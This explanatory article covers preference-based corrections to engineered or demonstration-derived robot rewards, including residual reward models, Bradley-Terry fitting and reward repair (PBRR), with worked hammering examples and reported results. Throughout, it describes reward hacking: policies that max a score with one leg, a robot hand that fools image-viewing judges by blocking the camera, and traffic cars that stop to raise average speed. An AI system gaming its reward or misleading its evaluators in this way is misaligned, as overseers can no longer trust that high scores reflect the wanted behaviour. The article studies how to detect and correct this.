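# Preference feedback as a correction to engineered or demonstration-derived robot rewards

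## Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons in robot learning

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula called the reward scores each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the total score. An engineer or a language model can write the reward, or an algorithm can infer it from recordings of a person doing the task. Rewards from all three sources tend to leave something out, and a robot trained on an incomplete reward may score well while doing the job badly.

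Preference feedback offers a remedy. A judge watches two clips of the robot and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward to many such choices. Some methods learn the whole reward this way. Others keep an existing reward, called the base reward, and use the comparisons to correct it.

The running example is a robot arm that has a hammer and a nail standing in a block. The person wants the arm to grip the hammer by its handle and drive the nail with the head. The arm could instead grip the head and knock the nail in with the handle, and many plausible reward functions would score this just as highly.

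### Policy, trajectory, reward and return

At each time step the arm is in some state *s* (its joint angles, the positions of hammer and nail) and takes an action *a*, such as a velocity for the gripper. The policy is the rule that picks actions from states, usually a neural network. Running the policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The reward r(s, a) gives one number per step, and the return adds these numbers up, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

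R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so a preference for the head over the handle has no effect unless the reward includes it. The true reward would express everything the person wants, but the learner has no access to it. An engineer writes a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward and may differ from it.

### Rewards that engineers write

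Engineers commonly build a reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …, where each feature φ measures something relevant and each weight w sets its importance. *Leveraging Language for Accelerated Learning of Tool Manipulation* (2022) used this one for hammering:

r = 0.1 × max(0, 1 − distance from gripper to tool) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 − distance from tool to nail) + 0.5 × max(0, 1 − distance from nail to the end of its hole)

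Each distance is a fraction of its starting value, so the reward is at most 0.7 per step and 28 over a 40-step episode, before discounting. The first two terms reward moving the arm to the hammer and the hammer to the nail, and the third rewards driving the nail. The researchers reported that they had to tune this reward carefully, while simpler formulas were enough for pushing and lifting.

The formula refers to the "tool" without distinguishing its head from its handle. That suited the experiment, which covered 36 objects including a spoon, a banana and a wineglass. But the formula is incomplete for someone who wants a hammer used as a hammer, because, as written, it rewards driving a nail with the handle.

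An engineer who notices that a robot can earn reward in an unintended way can change the reward. In *Manipulate as Human*, Ma, Tian and Gao (2025) marked a striking point on the hammer by hand and rewarded the contact force at that point (weight 100,000) and the point's closeness to the nail (weight 1), so hitting the nail with the handle is no longer rewarded. This reward still leaves out the back-swing, which people use to store energy for the blow. Robots that optimise for task completion typically place the hammer over the nail and strike straight down. Ma and colleagues considered the back-swing difficult to encode in an objective, so they took it from five short video clips of two people hammering.

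Engineered rewards often omit something the designer wants. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, trained simulated robot hands on engineered rewards for 20 tasks and found policies that finished the task with twisted or over-stretched fingers. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a simulated two-legged walker that reached the maximum score on its benchmark's reward while using only one leg. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores high on the given reward but fails to do what the designer wanted.

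### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning removes the need to write a reward by hand. A person demonstrates the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which those demonstrations would be good choices. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a common version in which the features are known, the weights are not, and the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its total reward. The inference therefore assumes that the demonstrator came close to the best behaviour, but people often do not. Arms with many joints are hard to steer by hand, so a person guiding one towards a nail may produce slow, glancing taps, and the algorithm may then infer that such taps are the goal. Bıyık and colleagues also cite a driving study which suggests that people want an autonomous car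 to drive more timidly than they do themselves, in which case even a faithful copy of their driving would miss their preference.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison requires less of a person than a demonstration does. The judge watches two segments, which are short stretches of trajectory, and says which is better. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting such judgements, gave its judges written rules for clips of a robot hand hammering. The deeper nail wins; at equal depth, the smoother action wins; a clip in which the hammer slips out of the hand loses; and if none of these rules decides, the judge may call a tie. The rules are themselves a small specification, and a judge who followed them literally would favour a clip in which the robot drove the nail deeper by striking it with the handle.

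To turn choices into a reward, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of the learned reward over segments A and B, normally without discounting. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference matters. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty.

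Suppose the hammering formula above is used to score two ten-step clips of the arm. In clip A, the arm uses the hammer's head properly but spends a few steps on the swing, and earns, say, 4.0. In clip B, the arm holds the hammer by its head and presses the handle against a half-driven nail, which earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.45 a step, or 4.5 in total. Under the model, the probability that a judge prefers A is then 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38, but the judge picks A.

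Training penalises that mismatch with the cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −[y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A)]

Here y is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is −log 0.38, about 0.97. If training changes the reward until A leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The algorithm adjusts the reward to reduce the average loss over all stored comparisons.

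### The standard training loop

A reward that fits the first clips may fail on the behaviour that it then produces, so most methods alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy. Researchers call the whole procedure preference-based reinforcement learning. PEBBLE gave it a form that later work still builds on. Before the judge sees anything, the policy spends a short period seeking out unfamiliar states, because a fresh policy moves at random and random twitching is hard to rank. Then the loop begins:

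1. The policy acts, and the algorithm stores every step in a memory, the replay buffer.
2. At fixed intervals the algorithm draws pairs of segments from that experience and puts them to the judge. It favours pairs for which its own prediction is close to even.
3. It fits the reward, an ensemble of three small neural networks, to all the answers so far by means of the cross-entropy loss.
4. It relabels the replay buffer, giving each stored step a new score from the updated reward.
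5. It updates the policy on the relabelled experience and returns to the first step.

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns quickly because it reuses old experience. Each time the reward changes, the scores stored with that experience go out of date, so PEBBLE has to relabel them. Otherwise, a handle strike from an hour ago would keep the high score it earned before the judge objected. When Lee and colleagues removed relabelling in a test on a four-legged walker, performance dropped markedly.

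With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. It did the same on six simulated arm manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using from 2,500 answers for easier tasks to 50,000 for harder ones.

### Scripted teachers

A program called a scripted teacher, not a person, gave those thousands of answers by adding up the true reward over each segment and choosing the segment with the larger total. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that human input is too slow for testing many algorithms, and that with real people the experimenter has no access to the reward behind their choices. A scripted teacher answers at once, and because its reward is known, the experimenter can measure exactly how well the trained robot does. Scripted teachers remain standard. Cao, Rogel-García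 and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used one for their main simulations, with PEBBLE as their baseline.

Algorithms look better when tested with a perfect teacher, so B-Pref includes teachers with faults. One flips 10% of its answers, one chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip pairs in which both clips are poor or declare ties. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and an older method often did poorly with the teachers that could give wrong answers. Skipping and ties did not have this effect, and on the four-legged walking task they led to better results than perfect answers.

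In these experiments, an engineer writes the scripted teacher's reward in code. The experiments therefore test whether a learner can recover that reward from comparisons, but not whether people would supply something an engineer could not. The learner can also inherit flaws in the code. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), a program trained on Meta-World's rewards labelled the data in place of people. The proposed method earned the highest return on the door-opening task but had a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecise reward.

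### What a comparison costs

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. It carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the current reward predicts the answer with probability 0.88, the expected information is about half a bit, and part of that may reflect the judge's inconsistency. Ten perfect answers could single out one reward among 1,024 candidates, which is plenty for choosing between a few sets of weights. A neural network with no prior information about hammers or nails needs far more. A demonstration provides much more information than a comparison because it shows a whole course of action.

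Choosing informative questions helps a robot learn a person's preferences, but only if the person can answer them. Suppose a car has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. In theory, the best question splits the range in half by asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but no passenger could tell those speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues use this example to argue that a robot should weigh how easily a person can answer a question as well as how much the answer would reveal.

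Comparisons also don't record how much better the preferred behavior was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the method's fundamental limits. The paper classes another problem, that judges may not see everything that matters, as one that better methodology could address. Its example is a robot hand that people trained to grasp an object by judging flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same from that angle as reaching for it.

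Comparisons also take human time. Ding and colleagues hired five people who made 1,000 comparisons per round at 10 to 20 seconds each, or roughly three to six hours of work. At that pace, PEBBLE's largest budget, 50,000 answers for one simulated task, would take between 139 and 278 hours. Smaller goals take far less time. In PEBBLE's trials with human judges, who were the researchers themselves, 200 answers were enough to get the walker using both legs, and no trial took more than an hour of a person's time.

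### Three uses of comparisons

These difficulties are the main argument for starting from an existing reward. The hammering formula already encodes where the nail is and that it should go in, so comparisons could focus on how the robot uses the hammer's head and handle. *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that written rewards are often misaligned with what people want, that learning a reward from scratch requires a dataset that is expensive to collect, and that repairing the written reward may avoid both problems.

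A written reward can be corrected by adding a learned term, called a residual, so that the sum agrees with the judge, as Cao and colleagues do. It can also be corrected by adjusting the weights of its terms or choosing among them. The judge can be a model instead of a person. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), vision-language models, which process images and text together, both write the explicit reward and compare videos to train the residual. In the hammer example, if no feature distinguishes the head from the handle, changing the weights cannot make the arm treat them differently, so the reward needs a new term.

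Comparisons can refine a reward inferred from demonstrations. A person guides a robot arm a few times, inverse reinforcement learning produces a rough reward, and comparisons then clarify what the demonstrations left vague, such as how hard to strike. Bıyık and colleagues use this order and prove that, under their assumptions, collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields the most information.

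Methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, such as T-REX, do not assume that the demonstrator was skilled. A judge compares the recorded attempts with each other, and the algorithm learns a reward that explains the resulting ranking. If the recordings show only clumsy hammer taps, some slightly better than others, the learned reward can in principle score a clean blow above all of them.

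## Adding a learned correction to a written reward

An engineer who suspects a fault in a written reward can leave the formula as it is and train a neural network to add or subtract points at each step. Cao and colleagues call the result a residual reward model. In the hammering task, the formula would still reward the arm for driving the nail deeper, and the network would subtract points whenever the arm used the handle to do it.

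### Base plus residual

Write b(s, a) for the base reward and g(s, a) for the residual. The robot trains on their sum:

r(s, a) = b(s, a) + g(s, a)

The base never changes. Training adjusts only the network that computes g, using the same Bradley-Terry model and cross-entropy loss as ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning, but applied to the sum. For two clips A and B,

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(base gap + residual gap)))

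The base gap is B's total base reward minus A's, and the residual gap is the same difference for the residual. Since the network cannot change the base gap, it only has to learn the difference between the formula's ranking and the judge's.

Suppose each clip lasts two steps. In clip A, the arm holds the hammer by its head and presses the handle against a nail that is 60% driven. The hammering formula gives this 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 a step, or 1.0 in total. The person prefers clip B, in which the arm has gripped the hammer by its handle but has not yet moved it towards the nail, although the formula gives this only 0.1 a step, or 0.2 in total.

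The base gap is −0.8, so without a residual the model gives B a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)) = 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. If training subtracts 0.5 at each of A's two steps, A's total falls to zero and B leads by 0.2. B's probability rises to 0.55 and the loss drops to 0.60. Further training would widen the lead, but the gradient would shrink because it is proportional to the probability the model gives A (0.69 at first, 0.45 after the correction).

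The residual is a function of the state and action, so a correction learned from one handle press carries over to similar situations, which may include some where it is wrong. For example, if every handle press that the judge rejects also involves a half-driven nail, the network could learn to penalise half-driven nails.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that any true reward can be written as the base reward plus a correction, so this split doesn't exclude any true reward. They also suggest that learning the correction might take fewer comparisons, because it may be simpler than the whole reward. For example, a correction that specifies which end of the hammer to use is simpler than a full reward that also has to specify the location of the nail, the direction it should travel and the need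 to pick up the hammer first.

### The residual reward model step by step

Cao and colleagues built their method on PEBBLE and changed it as follows:

1. Training skips PEBBLE's opening period of exploration, because the base reward can guide the arm from the start.
2. At each step, the program computes the base reward and feeds it to the residual network together with the state and the action. It adds the network's output to the base and stores both the base and the sum in the replay buffer.
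3. Every 5,000 steps, the judge compares 50 pairs of clips, each 50 steps long. Over a million steps this comes to 10,000 answers.
4. The program fits the residual to the stored answers, relabels the replay buffer with the new sums and carries on training, as in PEBBLE.

Including the base score among the network's inputs makes a correction such as "discount high base scores" easy to learn. The input adds no information, since the network could in principle compute the score from the state and action, but the network no longer has to learn that computation.

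The residual network has the same design as PEBBLE's reward model, including a final tanh function that keeps its output between −1 and 1. PEBBLE applies this bound to the entire reward, where it does little more than set the scale, but in a residual model it limits how far the comparisons can move the reward from the engineer's formula.

Cao and colleagues found that training became unstable when they pre-trained a single network and then switched its loss to fine-tune it on comparisons. A fixed base reward avoids this switch, and fine-tuning cannot erase the base.

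### A prior centred on the base reward

The additive scheme also follows from Bayes' rule, if one treats the engineer's formula as a first guess. Let D be the set of comparisons. Then

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) × p(r)

The prior p(r) expresses what the engineer believed before any comparison came in. Assume that at each state-action pair x in the clips, the true reward follows a normal distribution centred on the base reward, with standard deviation τ. The logarithm of the prior is then, up to a constant,

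log p(r) = −(1 / 2τ²) Σ (r(x) − b(x))² = −(1 / 2τ²) Σ g(x)²

because r − b is the residual. The logarithm of p(D | r) is the sum, over all comparisons, of the log-probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. The most probable reward therefore maximises

Σ log P(judge's choice) − (1 / 2τ²) Σ g(x)²

or, with the signs flipped, minimises

−Σ log P(judge's choice) + (1 / 2τ²) Σ g(x)²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, summed over comparisons. The second penalizes departures from the formula. A small τ means the engineer is sure of the formula, and it makes the penalty steep. Averaging the loss over N comparisons requires dividing the penalty by N too, so the pull towards the formula weakens as answers accumulate. An earlier version of the paper divides only the comparison term, which would keep the pull equally strong regardless of the number of answers.

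In practice, Cao and colleagues keep the residual small with tanh instead of the penalty. This amounts to a different prior, under which every residual between −1 and 1 is equally plausible and anything outside that range is impossible. The normal prior penalizes larger corrections more heavily, but enough consistent answers can justify a correction of any size. Tanh does not penalize a correction of 0.9, but it rules out one of 1.1 however many answers support it.

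### The scale of the base reward

Because the residual is bounded, the scale of the base reward matters. Multiplying the hammering formula by 10 doesn't change the best policy for an arm trained on the formula alone, but it raises clip A's reward to 10 and clip B's to 2. The residual can subtract at most nearly 1 from each of A's two steps and add at most nearly 1 to each of B's, which leaves A at about 8 and B at about 4. The person still prefers B, but the model can't give that preference a probability above 0.018, however many more comparisons are collected.

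A residual that stays between −1 and 1 can reverse the order of two clips only if their base rewards differ by less than 2 per step on average. The original clips differ by 0.4 per step, so multiplying the formula by 5 raises the difference to 2 and makes a reversal impossible. With the normal prior, the correction would remain possible at any scale, but the penalty would grow with the scale. Tying the two clips takes a residual of 0.2 per step at the original scale and 2 per step after multiplying the formula by 10, which makes the penalty a hundred times higher.

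The scale of the base reward therefore determines how confidently it predicts the judge's choices, whether or not the engineer intended that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a base reward gap of 8 implies that the judge will disagree with the formula about once in 3,000 comparisons. Engineers rarely choose their units with this in mind. Ma and colleagues, for instance, gave the contact force on the hammer a weight of 100,000.

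A designer may sometimes want a term in the written reward to be too large for the learned correction to override. Cao and colleagues illustrate the split between base reward and residual with a car. Its base reward is 10 per step near the goal, −1 near an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and its residual captures harder matters such as a safe speed. Without rescaling, a residual learned from comparisons could make touching an obstacle score higher than not touching one, because that gap is only 1, but it could not make an ordinary spot score higher than the goal, because that gap is 10.

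The method normalises the base to keep it in proportion to the residual, but the current version of the paper describes two incompatible ways of doing so. In the main text, the method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In the appendix, it only divides, by the standard deviation or by 1, whichever is larger. Subtracting the mean makes no difference when both clips have the same length, but the division does. Under the main text's rule, every base has a standard deviation of 1, so the engineer can't use scale to express confidence in it. The appendix's rule scales a base down only if its standard deviation is above 1, so the engineer can express low confidence with a small base but can't express high confidence with a large one.

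### What comparisons leave open

Many residuals fit the same answers. In the simplest case, the network can add a constant, say 0.3, to every step without changing the comparison between two clips of equal length. This offset is harmless in Meta-World, where every episode in these experiments lasts 500 steps, but in a task that ends when the nail is in, it could encourage the arm to delay the last blow by adding 0.3 to the reward for each extra step.

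Potential shaping is a more general case. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward of a step from state s to state s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ measures how close the hammer is to the nail, the arm earns points for moving the hammer closer and loses them for moving it away. Over a whole trajectory, all the potentials cancel except those at the two ends. Potential shaping therefore never changes which policies are optimal, a result from 1999.

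Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could recover about the reward from unlimited comparisons by a judge whose errors are assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge compares fragments of every length, the answers determine the reward of every step that can physically occur. This requires some odd questions, such as whether one step is better than no steps at all. If the judge compares only complete trajectories, the answers leave potential shaping undetermined, as long as the potential is the same in every starting state. They also give no information about states the robot can never reach.

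Most robot experiments use clips of a fixed length, which fall between these cases. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ at the end of a clip minus Φ at its start. Comparing two clips can therefore reveal the shaping only if they start or end in different states.

Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons leave the scale of the reward undetermined, since doubling the reward changes none of the answers. A judge who sometimes errs does provide information about scale, because picking B over A 55% of the time in effect reports a reward gap of 0.2. Most of the experiments below use a scripted teacher that never errs. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a correct gap widens, so error-free answers tend to push the residual towards its limits, where it can outweigh a small base reward.

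All of this assumes that judges add up reward over the clip. *SP3O* (2026), which trains policies on comparisons without learning a reward, repeats Knox and colleagues' 2022 objection that people may prefer a clip because of where it ends. A clip that ends with the hammer poised over the nail looks promising even if nothing has happened yet. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge each action by its advantage, meaning how the reward expected after that action compares with the reward otherwise expected from that state. If people judge this way, and compare each action with the best available, a residual fitted to their answers will absorb a shaping term. That should largely preserve the best policy, but it is another reason not to treat a learned residual as a list of what the engineer forgot.

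### Results in simulation

The current version of the paper covers eight simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. Some of its base rewards came from a language model, including the one GPT-5 wrote for Walker, a simulated walking robot. Unless stated otherwise, the detailed figures below come from an earlier version, which covered five Meta-World tasks with five seeds.

For those five tasks, Cao and colleagues wrote deliberately simple formulas. The gripper-distance base is the negative distance from the gripper to the object. The object-distance base is the negative distance from the object to its target, and the full base is the sum of the two. A scripted teacher answered the comparisons using Meta-World's own reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over a million training steps, so they reflect both how early a method learns and how well it performs at the end.

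| Task | PEBBLE (no base) | Object-distance base + residual | Gripper-distance base + residual | Full base + residual | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 70.6 | 75.7 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 91.4 |
| Sweep-into | 28.2 | 32.3 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 79.8 |
| Window-open | 84.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| Door-unlock | 73.7 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Door-open | 64.9 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 91.2 |
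| Average | 64.4 | 69.9 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 89.0 |

Most of these figures have a 95% confidence interval of ±5 to 8 points. The gains on Sweep-into, in which the arm sweeps a puck into a hole, are well outside that range, but those on Window-open and Door-unlock are not.

The gripper-distance base did nearly as well as the full base, although it contains nothing about what to do with the object. Cao and colleagues conclude that a good base rewards whatever the robot has to do first. Until the arm finds the door handle, nothing happens to the door in its clips, so comparing them is a slow way to teach it to open the door. The exception is window-open, where the object-distance base was slightly ahead.

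The same approach improved two other preference-based methods, SURF and MRN, on the two tasks tried with each. It also helped a version built on PPO, a less data-efficient training algorithm, but that version's success rate on Sweep-into rose only from about 10% to 20% after three million steps.

All these tests measure what a base reward adds to learning from comparisons. An engineer who already has a written reward wants to know what comparisons add to it, and there is less evidence on that. On Door-unlock, soft actor-critic trained on a base alone reached at most 60% success, and adding the residual raised this to 100%. On the other four tasks, the arm learned quickly from some bases without any comparisons. Cao and colleagues remark that the full base comes close to the true reward on most tasks, and they exclude it when discussing which base to choose.

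The residual made a larger difference when the arm had to work from camera images. There the program had access to the gripper's position, the object's starting position and the target, but not the object's position after the start. One base rewarded closeness to the object's starting position, and another subtracted a point whenever the arm left a region around the expected path. Trained on either base alone, the arm almost never succeeded. With the residual, average success over training on Sweep-into was 45% for the starting-position base and 40% for the path base, against 2% for PEBBLE and 85% for the true reward. The comparisons made up for much of the essential information missing from these bases, the object's current position. However, the scripted teacher got that position from the simulator, and the engineer could not measure it from images.

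### Fewer answers and wrong answers

When Cao and colleagues reduced the number of answers on Button-press, the base reward prevented most of the drop in success. With 5,000 answers, PEBBLE finished at 94% success and the residual model with the full base reward at 97%. With 1,000 answers, PEBBLE fell to 59%, while the residual model stayed at 97% with the full base and finished at 96% with the gripper-distance base. With the object-distance base, it dropped to 84%. On Sweep-into with 5,000 answers, PEBBLE reached 38% and the residual model with the full base reached 96%.

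The timing of the answers mattered as well as their number. PEBBLE reached 85% on Button-press with 2,000 answers in batches of 10, but only 55% with 2,500 answers in batches of 50 at longer intervals. The full base reached 98% and 100%, respectively, under those conditions. These results would be more informative about comparisons if the full base were further from the true reward, because a formula that can nearly do the job by itself will seem to need few answers.

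Wrong answers did much more harm. The current version tests teachers that get 10% and 15% of answers wrong. In the earlier version, a teacher that flipped 10% of its answers on Button-press cut PEBBLE's average success over training from 71% to 18%, and cut that of the full base with residual from 88% to 33%. With the object-distance base the figure was 17%, no better than PEBBLE. The scale of the base may be part of the reason. Distances across a table are fractions of a metre, while the residual can reach 1, so the residual can outweigh the base whether it has learned from right or wrong answers. If the full base alone suffices for Button-press, then the faulty comparisons made the arm perform worse than it would have with no comparisons.

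By contrast, a teacher that sampled its answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities did almost no damage, with PEBBLE averaging 75% and the full base 86%. Such a teacher errs mainly when two clips are nearly equal. Meta-World's reward runs up to 10 per step, so two 50-step clips that differ by 0.1 per step are 5 points apart, and the teacher picks the worse one less than 1% of the time. A teacher that flips answers at random also gets obvious pairs wrong. People probably make both kinds of mistake, such as misjudging a close pair or pressing the wrong key.

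### Human judges and a real arm

In the one experiment with human feedback, five volunteers judged clips of the Window-open task. The budget was 400 answers, with 20 collected every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps. The judges whom Ding and colleagues hired took 10 to 20 seconds per answer, and at that pace 400 answers would take between one and a little over two hours. The residual model, using the object-distance base, learned faster than PEBBLE.

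In the earlier version of the paper, the interface displayed each clip's cumulative reward above the animation to help people who could not decide. Cao and colleagues defend this by arguing that people do not rely on the number alone, and they show pairs in which most people preferred the clip with the lower score. But the volunteers could still see the kind of information that a scripted teacher uses. The experiment shows that the method works with a few hundred human answers, but it is weak evidence that people contributed something no formula contained.

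Cao and colleagues also tested their policies on a real Franka arm, a seven-jointed research robot. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, and a program rather than people generated all the comparisons, using the true reward. At several points in training, they copied the policies to the real arm and ran 20 trials for each of three seeds, so each reported figure is based on 60 trials.

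In the Reach task, the base reward measured distance along only one of three axes. After 50,000 steps, the residual model succeeded in 45% of trials and PEBBLE in 33%. Both reached 93% at 100,000 steps, and at 150,000 the residual model reached 100% and PEBBLE 95%, a difference of three trials. In the Push task, with the gripper-distance base reward, the residual model succeeded in 70% of trials after 600,000 steps and 95% after 800,000, compared with 50% and 90% for PEBBLE. In the Pick-and-Reach task, the residual model scored 85% and 95% at the same step counts, while PEBBLE never succeeded.

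The true reward that the program used for Push and Pick-and-Reach has two parts, one for bringing the gripper to the cube and one for bringing the cube to its goal. The base measures the same gripper-to-cube distance as the first part, so it gave the arm half of the task's reward in advance. It was also easier to learn from, because the true reward is almost flat when the gripper is more than about 30 centimetres from the cube, whereas the base keeps rising throughout the approach. That may be why PEBBLE made no progress on the hardest task. The experiment supports the claims that a partial formula speeds up learning and that the resulting policies still work on real hardware.

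### A base reward with the wrong sign

The most surprising result came when Cao and colleagues negated the full base reward, so that it rewarded keeping the gripper away from the object and the object away from its target. Soft actor-critic could not learn the task from this reward alone, but with the residual added, the arm reached 100% success. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to bad base rewards.

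The tanh bound limits how far such a recovery can go. To rank states correctly, the residual has to rise at least as fast as the negated base falls, but it can rise by only 2 units, from −1 to 1. It can therefore overcome the negated base everywhere only if the base's values span less than 2. Fully restoring the original slope would require a span of less than 1, because the residual would have to cancel the wrong slope and then add the right one.

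Whether the base fits within those limits depends on whether the main text or the appendix describes the normalisation correctly. If the program divides by the standard deviation, as in the main text, and the base values follow a bell curve, a band 2 units wide holds about 68% of the steps. Some of the wrong slope must remain outside that band. The arm might still succeed, since a policy can be good even if some states are ranked in the wrong order. Under the appendix's rule, a base measured in fractions of a metre has a standard deviation below 1 and passes through unchanged. The sum of two such distances would normally span less than 2, so the residual could override it completely. In that case the recovery is unsurprising and is weak evidence about a base with larger units.

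A negated reward is also unusually easy to correct, because it measures exactly the right distances and the residual network receives its value as an input. The network only has to learn that lower is better. The training record fits this explanation. The negated base dominated the summed reward for the first 30,000 steps, or about 300 answers. By 50,000 steps, or about 500 answers, the summed reward agreed with the true reward on nearly every pair, and the residual soon outweighed the base.

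Even so, in a further run on Door-unlock, the residual model with the negated base learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no base. An engineer with good reason to think a formula had the wrong sign would have done better to discard it.

A written reward usually fails because the engineer left something out, such as the distinction between the hammer's head and its handle, and seldom because the sign is wrong. The base value then gives the network no information about what is missing, and the policy may become very good at exploiting the omission before the judge has seen enough of that behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a plain additive correction on benchmarks built around such exploitation, and it did substantially worse than a method that also changes which clips the judge compares and how the residual learns from them.

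## Repairing a written reward that the learner exploits

An incomplete reward can still help a robot make progress, as Cao and colleagues' gripper-distance reward did by bringing the arm to the door handle. Other written rewards produce unwanted behaviour, and a more capable learner can make that behaviour worse.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes such a case in a traffic simulator, where a policy controls some autonomous cars on a highway with an on-ramp. The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Larger policy networks learned to stop their cars so that they never merged. The vehicles already on the highway, which far outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose.

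Correcting a reward that the learner exploits is harder than filling a gap in one, because the policy does little except exploit it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for this situation. Like a residual reward model, PBRR adds a learned correction to the written reward, but it differs in which behaviours the judge compares and how it learns the correction from the judge's answers.

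### Comparing the policy with a reference policy

One test problem is a small grid in which a robot should water nine tomato plants. The true reward gives credit for the first visit to each plant. The written reward also gives credit for standing on a sprinkler cell, from which the plants look watered when they are not. A robot trained on the written reward walks to the sprinkler and stays there.

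Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first tried an ordinary residual, learned from the judge's comparisons between runs of the current policy. Three tomato plants lie on the way to the sprinkler, and the judge preferred runs that visited more of them. The residual therefore raised the reward along that route, and the next policy took it again. No run explored the top half of the grid, so further comparisons only refined the reward in places the robot already went.

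PBRR compares the current policy with a reference policy instead:

1. A standard algorithm, PPO, trains a policy on the current reward, which at first is the written reward alone.
2. The program records *k* runs of this policy and *k* runs of the reference policy. The judge compares every run in one set with every run in the other, which makes k² comparisons.
3. The program fits a new correction network to all the comparisons collected so far and adds its output to the written reward.
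4. The loop returns to the first step.

For hammering, the reference policy might be an old controller that only taps the nail lightly with the hammer's head. It does not have to perform well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got largely the same results when they replaced their usual reference policies with randomly initialised networks. They conclude that the reference policy should cover different states and actions from the exploit, and that its performance matters much less.

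A mixed version gave half of each batch to comparisons within the current policy. Performance fell early on in two of the four test problems and in later rounds in a third. In one of these, pandemic response, the mixed version eventually overtook the original, so such comparisons may become useful once the learner has stopped exploiting the reward.

### A loss that favours lowering the exploit

PBRR's correction g(s, a, s′) depends on the state, the action and the next state. Let g(τ) be its discounted total over a run τ. The program sorts the comparisons into two groups. In agreed pairs, the written reward gave the higher score to the run that the judge preferred. In disputed pairs, it did not. The program then minimises the sum of three terms:

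cross-entropy loss of (written reward + g)
+ λ₁ × average over agreed pairs of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²]
+ λ₂ × average over disputed pairs of g(preferred run)²

The first term is the usual loss, which fits the corrected reward to the judge's answers. The second penalizes any correction to runs that the written reward ranked properly. The third penalizes raising the score of the preferred run in a disputed pair, but not lowering the score of the rejected one.

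Suppose the written reward gives a total of 10 to driving the nail with the hammer's handle and 6 to the timid taps with the head. The person prefers the taps. Before any correction, the Bradley-Terry model assigns this preference a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4)) = 0.018, and the loss is 4.02. The correction has to give the taps the higher total, and the table shows three ways to put them ahead by 2. The last two columns use a weight of 0.1 on the third term.

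| Correction | Handle strike | Head taps | Usual loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4.02 | 0 | 4.02 |
| Lower the strike by 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Lower the strike by 3, raise the taps by 3 | 7 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Raise the taps by 6 | 10 | 12 | 0.13 | 3.60 | 3.73 |

The usual loss does not distinguish between the three corrections because it depends only on the difference between the two totals. Its gradient pushes the totals by equal amounts in opposite directions, so if the network could adjust them independently, training would produce the even split. Of the three corrections, lowering the reward for the strike incurs the smallest penalty.

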